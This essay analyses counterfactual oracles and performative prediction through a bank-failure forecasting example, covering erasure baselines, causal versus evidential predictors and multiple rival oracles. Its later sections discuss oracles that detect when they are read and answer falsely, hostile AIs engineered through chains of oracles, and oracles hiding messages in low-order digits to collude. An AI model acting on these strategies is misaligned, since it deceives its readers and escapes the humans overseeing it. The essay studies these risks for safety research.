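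The most promising reply to premise 4 in this literature is that context makes the question fairly definite, once we know who is asking and why. Quine observed that one can say that Caesar, in charge during the Korean War, would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults. Which claim sounds right depends on whether the conversation is about his brutality or his weapons. Lewis accepted that closeness between worlds is vague, and thought its vagueness matched that of counterfactuals themselves. In the case of forecasts, a harbour master deciding whether to cancel tonight's bulletin is asking about a single missing bulletin, while a finance ministry deciding whether to keep paying for the service is asking about a country without one. Anyone who gives this reply accepts the conclusion, since the asker has added something, but the conclusion becomes much less worrying. The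 reply is harder to apply to a predictor that designers train on one objective and then offer to everybody, because the objective fixes the baseline before anyone has asked a question.

### What epidemiologists ask of an intervention

Epidemiologists have had a similar dispute about causes such as obesity. Hernán and Taubman argued that the outcome a person would have had "when assigned to a BMI of 20" is too vague, because people can reach that BMI through exercise or liposuction, for example, and the effect on mortality may depend on which. They concluded that any comparison involving such an outcome is ill defined unless the researcher has a specific intervention in mind. "The forecast has no influence" is vague in the same way, because it describes a state but not how the world would reach it.

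In *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce quote Hernán and Taubman. They think this demand goes too far, because obesity, high blood pressure and carrying a BRCA gene variant could no longer count as causes, and epidemiologists would study only interventions. VanderWeele and co-authors, who defend the demand, answered that an intervention has to be well defined but need not be humanly feasible. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) replied that the notion of an intervention was itself entirely unclear, and asked what makes one well defined.

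For forecasts, a workable standard is that a description of the baseline is specific enough when further detail would no longer change the outcome by an amount anyone cares about. This is a matter of degree. It matters to depositors whether the newspaper leaves a blank or prints an explanation, but not which typeface it uses. One has to know a good deal about depositors to tell which details matter.

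The dispute also suggests replacing the vague question with one about a specific intervention. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, which defends that approach, contrasts hypothetical interventions on race, which are hard to specify, with interventions on racism, which avoid those problems. Similarly, a forecaster can ask what happens if the newspaper withholds its number and prints a notice saying so, instead of asking about a world where the forecast has no influence.

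### A baseline that somebody carries out

Random erasure solves this problem in practice. The newspaper actually withholds some forecasts, and whatever depositors then do is the baseline, so nobody has to decide which possible world is closest. The argument's conclusion therefore no longer holds, because the question has a single right answer: the average outcome when forecasts are withheld this way.

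Erasure defines the world without the forecast partly through the designers' choices. They choose what appears in the newspaper after an erasure and what people do next. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure. If they test it only when the oracle recommends it, the erased cases contain no information about the treatment, however carefully the operators hide the answer.

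The baseline can also depend on ε, the probability of erasure. The size of ε made no difference to the best forecast earlier only because depositors read nothing into a blank. Suppose instead that they think the editor suppresses one forecast in a thousand for fear of causing a run, and that they can't tell an erasure from a suppression. Suppose also that they react to a blank in proportion to the chance that it is a suppression, and that if they were certain it was one, they would react as they would to a forecast of 0.30. If ε is one in a million, almost every blank is probably a suppression from their point of view, and the bank fails in about 0.28 of erased cases. If ε is one in a thousand, the two explanations are equally likely and the figure is 0.19. If ε is one in ten, almost every blank is an erasure and the figure is about 0.10. So rare erasures, which deprive the public of the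 fewest forecasts, can also give the least useful baseline. A notice saying that the newspaper withheld the forecast by lot would bring the figure down to 0.10 at any rate of erasure, if depositors believed it.

The procedure is harder to apply over long horizons. In the epidemic, the highest and lowest baselines are 1,500 and 900 cases after one week, but about 25,600 and 430 after eight weeks, so a difference in behaviour that hardly matters to a one-week forecast dominates a two-month one. An erasure must also cover the whole forecast period. If the newspaper hides a ten-year forecast today and publishes a nine-year forecast next year, the baseline includes the effect of the later forecast. To hide them all, the newspaper would have to say nothing about the bank for ten years, which would yield only one observation.

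Institutions that have always had forecasts raise a further difficulty, because people remember the old ones. Suppose depositors believe that blanks are random and fall back on last year's forecast when they see one. In the first year the oracle correctly answers 0.10. In the second year, depositors who see a blank act on the remembered 0.10, so the oracle's best answer is 0.16. Each later answer depends on the one before, and the answers rise towards the fixed point, 0.25.

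Memory therefore has the same effect as asking the oracle again after an erasure. If depositors react to a remembered forecast half as strongly as to a fresh one, the answers settle at 0.10/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.143. Memories fade, but professional training may last longer. Doctors who have used a risk score for years have probably learned from it which patients to worry about, and they will still know this when a hospital withholds the score.

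### A baseline that somebody names

A designer can instead specify the baseline without ever carrying it out. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the counterfactual oracle's answers are erased only in a "planning world", the model the system uses to work out its best answer, and real readers always see what it wrote. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents Armstrong's original design with a *twin network*, a causal graph containing the actual world and a counterfactual copy of it in which nobody reads the answer. The oracle's reward depends only on the copy. Since no real newspaper goes blank, no real depositor panics over a blank one, and the designer can specify that depositors in the planning world don't panic either.

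A default forecast can also take the place of silence. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, which Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein posted no later than January 2023, suggests replacing the oracle in the counterfactual with a simpler one that produces a fixed set of probabilities. The real oracle then predicts what would happen if people read the simple oracle's number. If the simple oracle always gives d for the bank, the answer is

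0.10 + 0.6d.

The forecast depends on the default, even though there is no loop and no choice between fixed points. A default of 0.05 gives a forecast of 0.13, and a default of 0.50 gives 0.40. Someone who wanted a frightening forecast could get one by choosing a high default, and the forecast would be correct. Hudson and Treutlein warn that it would be risky to let the oracle influence the choice of its replacement, though they think it would be easy to specify a particular model. The designers should probably publish the default next to the forecast. *Prediction, Performativity and Potential Outcomes* argues more broadly for forecasting potential outcomes, because such forecasts can support public argument as well as decisions. A forecast with an undisclosed default would be poor support for public argument.

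Under stipulation, unlike erasure, the world being predicted never occurs. Hudson and Treutlein point out that nobody can check a counterfactual outcome from outside, so training may push an oracle towards counterfactual worlds that are less accurate but easier to predict. In the bank example, the newspaper could avoid this problem by printing the stipulated number on a few randomly chosen occasions. It would then have real data on what happens when readers see that number in the usual place. But it would be printing a number it doesn't believe, and if it admitted this, readers would trust all its forecasts a little less, which would change the response function.

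### When silence sends people elsewhere

Depositors who find a blank space may buy another newspaper. If it prints a forecast of 0.20 and they react in the same way, the bank fails with probability 0.22, so the first newspaper's no-influence forecast includes the second one's influence. Much depends on whether the second newspaper also uses a counterfactual oracle, which can bring the fixed points back. Hudson and Treutlein argue that trying to remove the oracle more thoroughly makes the problem worse, because people in a world without the oracle have a reason to build one.

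One could go further and suppose a world where nobody can build an oracle. Hudson and Treutlein object that nobody knows how to train for this baseline, since no random draw can produce a world in which oracles are impossible, and that the world would be so unlike ours that answers to some questions would be of little use. A world without AI systems might still produce useful research on making AI safe, they say, but not good policies for delaying the deployment of very advanced AI. It is also unclear what such a world should exclude, because many existing systems make predictions, some of them self-fulfilling, and people can start an asset bubble without any machine.

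A commenter on the post proposed a different baseline in which oracles exist, but something like a law of nature prevents anyone from reading their predictions. People would then have no reason to build a second oracle, since it would be as useless as the first. The commenter also thought this world was more similar to ours than one without oracles. Another commenter objected that people who got no answer from an oracle would build one that worked. That is a good objection to hiding one oracle's answer, but not to this proposal, under which nobody could read the new oracle's predictions either.

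The proposal seems better than abolishing oracles, because the oracles and the companies and computers behind them can stay as they are. It has the same training problem, since the operators of one oracle can't hide the answers of all the others. It also leaves open what counts as an oracle. Depositors could still read a rating agency's report or ask an accountant. If the law of nature covers those too, it is hard to say how banks or depositors would behave. If it doesn't, the forecast is for a world in which people have shifted their trust from oracles to sources like these.

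## Conditioning on an unread forecast versus intervening to hide it

Suppose everyone agrees that, in the baseline, the bank's forecast goes unread and depositors infer nothing from its absence. "The chance of failure if nobody reads the forecast" can still mean two things. P(failure | unread) is the failure rate among banks whose forecasts happen to go unread, for whatever reason. P(failure | do(unread)) is the failure rate when an outside party hides the forecasts regardless of how the banks are doing. The two differ whenever the forecaster can learn something about the bank from its forecast going unread.

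### Silence as evidence of a crisis

The bank's failure probability of 0.10 can be an average over years with and without a financial crisis. Suppose a crisis has probability 0.2, and that without a forecast the bank fails with probability 0.30 in a crisis and 0.05 otherwise. Editors tend to hold back forecasts when markets are nervous, so forecasts go unread half the time in a crisis and 5% of the time otherwise.

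Intervening leaves the chance of a crisis where it was:

P(failure | do(unread)) = 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10.

Conditioning changes it. Forecasts go unread with probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14, and crises account for 0.10 of that 0.14. The chance of a crisis, given an unread forecast, is therefore about 0.71, and

P(failure | unread) ≈ 0.71 × 0.30 + 0.29 × 0.05 ≈ 0.23.

In this example, the silence is a sign of a crisis, and only the crisis harms the bank. Even if published forecasts had no effect, banks with unread forecasts would fail 23% of the time and the others about 8% of the time, so a careless analyst might conclude that publishing forecasts protects banks.

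Conditioning can also give a lower number than intervening. If editors skipped forecasts mostly in quiet years, so that a forecast was ten times as likely to go unread without a crisis as with one, conditioning would give about 0.056. If the newspaper draws lots to decide which forecasts go unread, a forecast goes unread with the same probability r in a crisis as in a calm year. The chance of a crisis given silence is then 0.2r/(0.2r + 0.8r) = 0.2, and conditioning and intervening both give 0.10. The counterfactual oracle relies on this random choice. Its best answer, 𝔼(F | E), is a conditional expectation, and it equals the result of an intervention only because a random device determines whether E occurs. A newspaper that scored its oracle whenever a forecast happened to go unread would train it towards 0.23 rather than 0.10.

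For someone who knows only that the forecast went unread, 0.23 is the correct probability of failure, but it is a misleading baseline for measuring the effect of publication. If the newspaper published the fixed point, 0.25, for every such bank, a quarter of them would fail. Measured against 0.23, publication appears to add two percentage points to the failure rate, but it actually adds fifteen.

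With good records, one can estimate the failure rate if forecasts were hidden using failure data from the unread cases alone. The failure rates among unread forecasts, 0.30 in crises and 0.05 in calm years, are weighted by how common crises and calm years are overall instead of how common they are among unread forecasts. This gives 0.10 again. Statisticians call this adjusting for a common cause, and it is only as reliable as the records. If the records miss half the crises, regardless of whether a forecast was read, the adjusted figure is 0.20, which is hardly better than no adjustment. A predictor that already knows whether there is a crisis need not adjust, because learning that the forecast went unread tells it nothing more about the risk of failure. It would answer 0.30 in a crisis and 0.05 in a calm year, whether "if" means conditioning or intervening.

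### Asking a language model for a world without predictors

Language models are first trained to predict each piece of a text from what came before, so they start out by learning conditional probabilities. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, treat a sufficiently good model as a predictor of the world and compare the process that collects its training data to a camera. A prompt is then an observation through that camera, and the model infers which states of the world would most likely have produced it before predicting what comes next. The inference can run backwards in time. If we learn that somebody will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was probably there yesterday. A user can condition only on observations, such as an article reporting that something happened, and not directly on the event itself.

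So a prompt written as a news story about a bank whose forecast never appeared should push the model's answer towards 0.23 or higher, because journalists rarely report a missing forecast in a calm year. Suppose they report half the missing forecasts in crises but only 5% of those in calm years. A story about a missing forecast then raises the chance of a crisis to 0.96 and the chance of failure to 0.29.

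English partly marks the difference through its verbs. *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (Konek and Levinstein, 2017) uses a standard example. If Oswald *did not* kill Kennedy, somebody else almost certainly did, but if Oswald *had not* killed Kennedy, probably nobody else would have. Similarly, the probability of failure is 0.23 for "if the forecast went unread" and 0.10 for "if the forecast had gone unread." Text contains plenty of sentences of both kinds, along with textbooks on causal inference, so learning conditional probabilities does not prevent a model from answering causal questions. The prompt can also describe the intervention. The probability of failure given that a fair lottery hid the forecast is an ordinary conditional probability, and it is 0.10.

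This suggests a simple test: give a model two descriptions of the same bank that differ only in why the forecast went unread, an editor's decision or a lottery, and check whether its estimate changes. If the prompt states all the probabilities, a correct answer shows only that the model can do the calculation. Leaving them out is more informative, because the model then has to work out for itself how a forecast going unread is connected to crises.

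Hubinger and colleagues were worried about much larger conditions than a missing newspaper forecast. They wanted to use a model to predict what people would write, such as research on AI safety, without the predictions becoming self-fulfilling. One way is to condition on a world in which people have powerful predictors and ignore them. But people are unlikely to do that, so the model's predictions will depend on what would explain their doing so, and the most likely explanation may be that a deceptive AI has already taken over. The condition is meant to remove the influence of AI, but the predicted text could then be whatever that AI would want its readers to see.

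They prefer a two-part condition in which people commit in advance to ignore the predictor's output if a random number generator produces a certain number, and the generator then produces that number. People could reasonably make this commitment, and a random number needs no explanation. The condition is the same lottery, described in a prompt instead of carried out.

The weakness is that no observation can guarantee that the generator was random. Let t be the model's probability that somebody has tampered with the generator so that it always produces the "ignore" number, and let ε be the chance that an honest generator produces it. Given that number, the probability of tampering is

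t / (t + (1 − t)ε).

If t and ε are both one in a thousand, this is about one half. If ε is one in ten, it is about 1%. So the rarer the erasure, the less reason there is to believe that an apparent one is real. Hubinger and colleagues argue more generally that a malign AI that knows which observations people will condition on can probably arrange for them to occur. If the model estimates that a condition is less probable than such an AI already existing, it should expect to be predicting that AI's output.

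Another approach is to give the model a believable reason for the absence of advanced AI. Suggested reasons include a disaster that destroys the factories that make computer chips, a catastrophic solar flare, and a nuclear war that enough safety researchers survive to continue their work. The event must be likely enough that the model does not assign more probability to an AI takeover as the explanation. But conditioning on such an event also brings in its other effects. That may be acceptable for theoretical research, but it is of little use for predicting whether a bank will fail next year, since the answer would describe a bank after a solar flare. An intervention would remove the AI systems and leave the rest of the economy alone, but a prompt that reports an event in the ordinary way cannot express that.

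Hubinger and colleagues also consider predicting only the past. Suppose users ask a model only about the time between the end of its training data and its construction. Its output cannot cause anything in that period, but its existence is still evidence about what happened then. If the model treats its existence as a fixed fact, it may favour histories in which somebody builds it. Similarly, if newspapers only commission forecasters after a wave of bank failures, a forecaster can infer from having a job that banks have been failing.

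They are pessimistic about conditioning on people ignoring the model's output, because other AI systems may anticipate the output even if people never see it. For the same reason, they are somewhat more hopeful about conditioning on a world with no powerful AI.

### Forecasts as evidence about what they do not cause

A hidden forecast can be evidence about what similar predictors have done. Suppose two newspapers license the same forecasting program and feed it the same data. One published its forecast last week, and depositors reacted in the usual way. The other puts its forecast in a sealed store, where nobody will read it before the year is out, so it cannot affect the bank. But if the hidden forecast is p, the published one was almost certainly p too, so the probability of failure given the hidden forecast is 0.10 + 0.6p, the same as if the second newspaper had published it.

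An *evidential* predictor calculates the probability of failure for each forecast by conditioning on it, P(failure | forecast p), and picks the forecast with the best expected score. For squared error, this is the calculation from the start of the report, and the best forecast is 0. A *causal* predictor uses P(failure | do(forecast p)), which does not vary with p because last week's newspaper is already out. If the other newspaper printed s, the causal predictor's best forecast is 0.10 + 0.6s.

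The causal predictor still has to estimate s, and its own inclinations are evidence about s. If it is inclined towards 0.10, then s was probably 0.10, and 0.16 would be a better forecast. Further corrections bring it to the fixed point, 0.25, which still looks best after the predictor chooses it. Philosophers call such a choice *ratifiable*. Treutlein and Hudson point out that the ratifiable forecasts are the fixed points when the outcome depends on an oracle's forecast only through a correlation of this kind. They connect this to the philosopher Hilary Greaves's 2013 comparison of evidential and causal theories of which beliefs to adopt. A causal theory in which the believer keeps revising in this way also gives the fixed points, while the evidential theory gives the forecast with the best expected score.

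| Forecast hidden, same program elsewhere | No-influence forecast | Causal predictor | Evidential predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bank | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Weaker bank | 0.30 | 0.75 | 1 |

Neither predictor gives the no-influence forecast, even though nobody reads what either of them writes, and this doesn't require a perfect correlation. If the other newspaper's forecast matches this one half the time and is 0.10 otherwise, the evidential predictor still gives 0 for the original bank, and the causal predictor gives about 0.19.

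The best argument for the evidential predictor is that the correlation is real and using it lowers the expected penalty. If both newspapers run a program that answers 0, its expected penalty is 0.10, compared with 0.1875 for a program that answers 0.25. A developer choosing between the programs on their average scores would pick the evidential one. A good forecaster can't ignore the correlation either. A causal predictor that assumed the other newspaper had printed 0.10, whatever its own answer, would answer 0.16. The other newspaper would then have printed 0.16 too, so the bank would fail with probability 0.196.

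For forecasting, the causal side seems to have the better argument. The evidential predictor answers 0 even though, by its own calculation, the bank will fail with probability 0.10. It chooses 0 only because that would be good news about a newspaper that went on sale last week, which is no use to anyone who wants to know about the bank. The causal predictor's 0.25 is the true probability of failure, given what the program has printed elsewhere. A developer might be tempted by the evidential program because it scores better on average, but a high score is worth having only as a sign of accurate forecasts, and here the higher score does not reflect greater accuracy.

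A causal predictor ignores mere correlations but still has an incentive to steer its readers. If its forecast is published, the reaction of depositors is an effect of the forecast, so P(failure | do(forecast p)) is h(p), and the causal predictor also does best by answering 0.

Greaves's most troublesome case, *Imps*, shows that the difficulty is more general. In Konek and Levinstein's retelling, Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with probability 1 − 0.5x, where x is her degree of belief that there is a child in front of her. If she believes what she sees, x is 1 and each of the ten comes out with probability 0.5. Her expected squared error over all eleven propositions is then at best 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, the ten will certainly come out, so she can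 predict them perfectly and her total error is 1, all from the false belief about the first child. Greaves concluded that any theory on which people should hold whatever beliefs produce the most accuracy will sometimes recommend an obviously irrational belief. A predictor scored on its total accuracy over many questions could have the same kind of incentive, for example if a false forecast about one large bank made ten smaller ones easy to predict.

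Konek and Levinstein reply that Greaves's argument fails to distinguish the act of coming to hold a belief from the belief itself. They hold that we should judge an act by what it causes and a belief by how well it fits the world. In an example they borrow from Elizabeth Anscombe, a man goes round a shop with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If the detective writes "butter" when he has bought margarine, the mistake is in her record, and she cannot make it a good record by swapping the contents of his basket. Emily may get what she wants by taking the bribe, but she then holds a belief she knows to be less accurate than another she could describe.

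This standard is attractive for predictors because it rules out lying for a better score. A predictor that publishes a forecast of 0 violates it because, by the predictor's own estimate, 0.10 would fit the resulting world better. But a predictor that can accurately predict how depositors react can meet the standard only at the fixed point, so the standard doesn't produce the no-influence forecast.

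A predictor that ignores its influence altogether would have to go further than causal decision theory. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Hudson and Treutlein propose a "lonely" version of the theory, which also leaves out a forecast's effect on other agents, including its readers. They call such an oracle *consequence-blind*. It is hard to get one by training, because a clever evidential oracle would give the same answers as a causal one on historical data. Hudson and Treutlein hope that causal reasoning is the default. Hubinger and colleagues think that controlling which decision theory a model learns would be extremely difficult, and doubt that a decision theory is the right way to describe how a predictor relates to its predictions.

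### When the predictor can tell that somebody will read its answer

The counterfactual oracle's guarantee fails when the oracle is certain that people will read its answer, because every answer then earns the same reward. An imperfect clue that they will read it is more realistic, and even that quickly weakens the guarantee.

Suppose the newspaper erases one forecast in a thousand, and its software usually stores the erased forecasts in a different file format, which the oracle can detect. One erased forecast in a hundred has the ordinary format by accident. An oracle that answers 0.10 when it sees the unusual format and 0 when it sees the ordinary one will make a scored mistake only once in 100,000 forecasts. Each mistake adds 0.01 to its expected squared error, an average of one ten-millionth per forecast. The guarantee technically still holds, because 0.10 remains the best answer in both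 formats. But a newspaper that makes 5,000 forecasts a year would wait about 20 years for a single scored case that could correct the oracle. Until then, nearly all the forecasts the public read would be uncorrected.

The oracle still earns no reward for giving its readers false answers. But an oracle that had acquired some other goal, such as calming depositors or provoking a bank run, could use false answers to pursue it and lose almost no reward.

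The answer should depend on clues about the bank itself, such as news of a crisis, but not on the file format, which has no bearing on the bank.

A prompt stating that nobody will ever read the answer is good evidence that somebody wrote the prompt and is waiting for an answer. Hubinger and colleagues warn that if the observations in a prompt are unlikely enough, a model may conclude that they are a prompt rather than real observations. It might then predict how a longer prompt would continue instead of what would happen in the world described. They doubt that users could keep a capable model from noticing, because some features of the real world are easier to check than to fake, such as the factors of a very large number. They put more hope in a model that recognises the prompt and still predicts what would follow if the condition were true, which does not require believing the condition.

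A speaker who knows that a question is about an imaginary world can still have other motives when answering it. Hudson and Treutlein compare this with a person whose friends ask whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight, and who may choose an answer that will impress them. Hudson and Treutlein would prefer an oracle that is unaware that people see its forecasts. Such an oracle is harder to build than one that knows this and has the right objective, because developers would have to remove the knowledge from the model or its training data, and the model might work it out from something as simple as the fact that machines can make predictions.

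In the file-format case, the newspaper's engineers can test the oracle without waiting for banks to fail. They can submit the same bank twice, once in each format, and compare the forecasts. Any systematic difference means that the oracle is responding to whether people will read its answer. Finding no difference rules out only the file format as a clue, and the oracle could still be using others.

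## Several predictors whose answers enter one another's baselines

Armstrong and O'Rorke warn that after a counterfactual oracle's answer is erased, nobody should put the same question to a second oracle and read its answer. Let E₁ and E₂ be the two oracles' erasure events. The first oracle's best answer is 𝔼(F | E₁), the mean outcome when nobody reads its answer. If people then turn to the second oracle, 𝔼(F | E₁) differs from 𝔼(F | E₁, E₂), the mean outcome when nobody reads either answer.

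Suppose the newspaper keeps a second oracle in reserve and prints its forecast whenever a draw erases the first oracle's. If a draw erases the reserve forecast too, the newspaper prints nothing, so the reserve oracle's best answer for the bank is 0.10. When the first oracle's forecast is erased, the newspaper almost always prints 0.10 instead, so the first oracle's best answer is 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.16. With two oracles in reserve, the first one's best answer is 0.196, and with many it is close to 0.25, the fixed point.

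### Ten newspapers

Rival newspapers get a similar result without anybody asking twice. The calculation comes from no paper and only extends the imaginary bank. Suppose n newspapers each run a counterfactual oracle on the same bank. Depositors give them equal weight, so a forecast p in one newspaper adds 0.6p/n to the chance of failure, and a blank adds nothing. Each newspaper draws its own lots and seldom erases. When one of them does, the other n − 1 forecasts are almost certainly on sale, so if every newspaper's forecast is p,

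p = 0.10 + 0.6 × ((n − 1)/n) × p.

The solution is 0.10 for one newspaper, 0.143 for two and 0.217 for ten, and it approaches 0.25 as n grows. If two oracles both start at 0.10, 13% of the banks in their erased cases fail. When they move to 0.13, 13.9% fail, and after a few more rounds they settle at about 0.143.

The result is worse if depositors who find one newspaper's forecast blank shift its weight to the remaining newspapers. Erasing a forecast then changes nothing, so each oracle solves p = 0.10 + 0.6p, and two newspapers are enough to produce p = 0.25.

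Each of the ten newspapers meets Dai's condition that an oracle must not influence its own training label, because nobody sees its hidden forecast. But the other nine newspapers' forecasts do influence that label. One forum commenter pointed out that unless the operators use the same random draw, the oracles learn from one another's published answers and end up making manipulative predictions.

"Manipulative" is too strong, because no oracle here is rewarded for steering depositors, but the harm can still be large. The weaker bank fails with probability 0.30 when nobody publishes a forecast. A single counterfactual oracle publishes 0.30, which raises the probability of failure to 0.48. Ten such oracles publish 0.65, which raises it to 0.69.

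Hudson and Treutlein describe the same problem with two AI companies, OpenAI and DeepMind, whose counterfactual oracles both forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts a world in which its own answer stays hidden and the other company's is public. They conclude that every equilibrium prediction is a fixed point. In the bank example, this is exactly true if depositors follow whichever forecast they can find, but only approximately true if each newspaper has its own share of influence. When there are several fixed points, the design does not determine which one a large group of oracles reaches.

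If all the newspapers share one draw, their forecasts for a given bank disappear together, and each oracle's best answer is 0.10, however many newspapers there are. Partial sharing can still help. If nine newspapers share a draw and the tenth draws alone, the answer is 0.110 for the nine and 0.159 for the tenth. If only five share a draw, their answer is 0.158.

### Rivals that train differently

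Most rivals would be ordinary predictors that retrain on whatever happened after publication. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* distinguishes several ways they can interact. Ten national newspapers affect one shared population, but institutions may also have their own populations, which pay some attention to what the others do. Suppose two regional newspapers each forecast a local bank, and depositors give their local newspaper a weight of 0.5 and the distant one 0.1. If both newspapers used counterfactual oracles, both would answer 0.111, so the small weight on the distant newspaper does little damage.

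Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, study ordinary learning algorithms that are *no-regret*, meaning that their average loss over time becomes no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. They prove that a random mixture of the models such an algorithm has generated is stable, meaning that no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produced. In one of their examples, which resembles the social-distancing case, the outcome is 0 after any forecast above one half and 1 after any other. If a learner retrains only on the latest outcome, its forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever, but if it retrains on its whole history, they get ever closer to one half.

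The theorem needs no assumption about how people respond, and it extends to several learners at once, such as navigation apps that jointly affect commuting times. Designers of a counterfactual oracle therefore have reason to expect rival predictors to drift towards self-consistent forecasts. If nine of the ten newspapers retrain in the ordinary way and one uses a counterfactual oracle, the nine settle at 0.248 and the oracle at 0.234. The oracle's forecast is then nearly the same as the others', even though it leaves out its own influence and they leave out nothing.

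Predictors that count their own influence settle on different forecasts. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) considers several banks that each train a model of loan defaults, and distinguishes two kinds of equilibrium. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each model has the lowest loss its owner can get, given the other models and counting its own effect on the data. A *performatively stable* equilibrium corresponds to the fixed point, so the newspapers' stable forecast is 0.25. In the Nash equilibrium under squared error, two newspapers both print 0, as a single score-seeking forecaster would. But ten newspapers each print 0.206, because each has only a tenth of the influence and gains little by reassuring depositors.

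Competition can also remove the incentive to steer decisions toward predictable outcomes altogether. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) studies a decision maker who asks for the probability of a good outcome under each available action and then picks the best action. In an example taken from Othman and Sandholm, the true probabilities are 0.50 for one action and 0.25 for another. Under the logarithmic score, an honest predictor expects −0.69. If it claims that the better action has only a 0.20 chance of success, the decision maker takes the worse one, which is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56. Hudson uses at least two predictors and subtracts from each one's score the average score of the others. A more predictable outcome then raises every predictor's original score equally, so none gains from it after the subtraction.

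He proves that this gets honest forecasts for the action the decision maker prefers, and that among symmetric scoring rules only zero-sum ones can do so. The proofs assume that all the predictors know the same true probabilities. His experiments were small, with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained without zero-sum scoring became more accurate about the chosen action, but their overall accuracy across the actions improved early and then fell. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy rose.

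Hudson's rule is for forecasts about actions, but the same subtraction works for the bank. Let two newspapers print p and r, so that the bank fails with probability q = 0.10 + 0.3p + 0.3r. Subtracting the rival's expected squared error cancels the uncertainty term, q(1 − q), and leaves

(p − q)² − (r − q)² = 0.4(p² − r²) − 0.2(p − r),

which is smallest at p = 0.25 whatever the rival prints. For the weaker bank the best forecast is 0.75, where a score-seeking forecaster with no rival would print 1. So zero-sum scoring takes away the reward for pushing a bank into certain failure, but the answer it favors is the fixed point, and a designer who wants 0.10 still needs erasures.

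| How the newspapers arrive at their forecasts | Two newspapers | Ten newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracles, one shared draw | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Counterfactual oracles, separate draws | 0.143 | 0.217 |
| Best own score, given the others' forecasts | 0 | 0.206 |
| Ordinary retraining | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Zero-sum scoring | 0.25 | 0.25 |

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to train several counterfactual oracles side by side, and Bengio and colleagues leave the case of several predictors to future work.

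### Oracles that come later

The other oracles may not exist yet. Hudson and Treutlein object to predicting a world without the oracle because people there would build another. If that second oracle also predicts a world without itself, that world would contain a third, and so on. The arithmetic is the same as for the reserve oracles, so the best answer is 0.16 with one successor and 0.196 with two.

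The consequences could be worse for an oracle that writes long answers. A forum user described to Armstrong how a hostile AI might use a series of oracles to cause itself to be built earlier. Suppose that on Monday an oracle forecasts something that people will observe on Wednesday, and that on Tuesday a hostile AI takes control for unrelated reasons. If an erasure hid Monday's answer, it is still in its sealed store, and the AI can make it come true or give the oracle the best possible score. Suppose the AI does this only for an answer that would have led its readers to build the AI on Monday. The oracle then gets its best score by writing such an answer. Erasures are rare, so people will probably read the answer and build the hostile AI a day early. An oracle that made a two-day forecast on Sunday now has a hostile AI within its own forecast period, and the process repeats.

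This story needs an unusual AI. As Dai noted, in the world where the erasure happened, the AI must be willing to make a small sacrifice that benefits only its counterpart in a world where people read the answer. The oracle needs only ordinary causal reasoning. Armstrong added that the chain can only hasten a hostile AI that would have arisen anyway. Dai's post on counterfactual oracles also lists a simpler danger, that an oracle may predict that a hostile AI or government will one day control its training signal, and write whatever would please that controller.

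Long chains may also be fragile. A chain of two-day forecasts made daily needs about 7,300 links to reach back twenty years. If each link independently holds with probability 0.999, the probability that they all hold is below one in a thousand. A chain of one-year forecasts made every six months needs only 40 links to cover the same period, and they all hold with probability 0.96. So most of the danger comes from oracles that forecast far ahead.

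### Coordination without communication

In 2019 Armstrong argued that two counterfactual oracles might cooperate without exchanging messages. Each would put into its answer the plans for an AI that gives the *other* oracle the maximum reward. An oracle cannot gain from its own message, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads that message. It gains when a draw erases its answer while people read the other oracle's answer and build the AI. Armstrong suggested that the message could sit in the least significant part of the output, where it would reduce accuracy only slightly.

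For the bank, an honest forecast has an expected squared error of about 0.09 in an erased case, and an AI that rigged the outcome could reduce this to 0. Writing a message in the digits after the third decimal place adds at most 0.000001 to the error. Each oracle therefore does very slightly better by not writing a message, whatever the other has written, but both do much better if both write one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each act in their own interest miss an arrangement that would benefit them both.

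A causal oracle takes the other's answer as given, so it leaves the message out. The argument works only for an oracle that reasons in some other way, for example by *functional decision theory*, under which an agent chooses as if it were settling the output of every system that reasons as it does. Suppose that writing the message raises by c such an oracle's estimate of the probability that the other has written one, and that a message people read produces the AI in time with probability w. The message is worth writing if 0.09cw exceeds 0.000001, that is, if cw is above about one in 90,000. If c is one in a hundred, w has to be above one in 900. The argument is weakest on w, because the digits of a probability have no room for the plans of an AI, readers would have to notice and decode the digits, and a message conspicuous enough to be persuasive would reduce accuracy further.

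Causal reasoning protects two causal oracles from each other, but Armstrong pointed out that it may not protect a causal oracle that exists alongside a functional one. Suppose the functional oracle can predict the causal oracle, and writes plans for an AI that will look up the causal oracle's stored answer and reward the oracle only if the answer contains a matching message. The causal oracle treats this as a fact about the world, so its best response is to include the message.

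Armstrong's critics on the forum thought the problem might be wider than he had described. One argued that it could arise without a hostile AI, through any argument that persuaded people to reward every oracle that made it. An oracle that did not know how many others existed would have more reason to try this, so the problem could start with fairly weak systems. Even a single oracle might try it unless it was sure that it was the only one. Armstrong replied that such a message works only if it takes effect within the forecast period and nobody reads the other oracle's answer, so it is unlikely to work at first.

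Another commenter suggested that the oracles don't need to bargain. One oracle forecasts share prices and another crop yields, and both sets of numbers encode the same hostile AI. Each oracle's forecast is correct because the AI released by the other oracle's numbers will go on to produce the numbers forecast. The two forecasts are consistent, but it is hard to see how training would find them, because oracles that start from ordinary forecasts and correct their errors move in small steps, as the newspapers did from 0.10 to 0.143.

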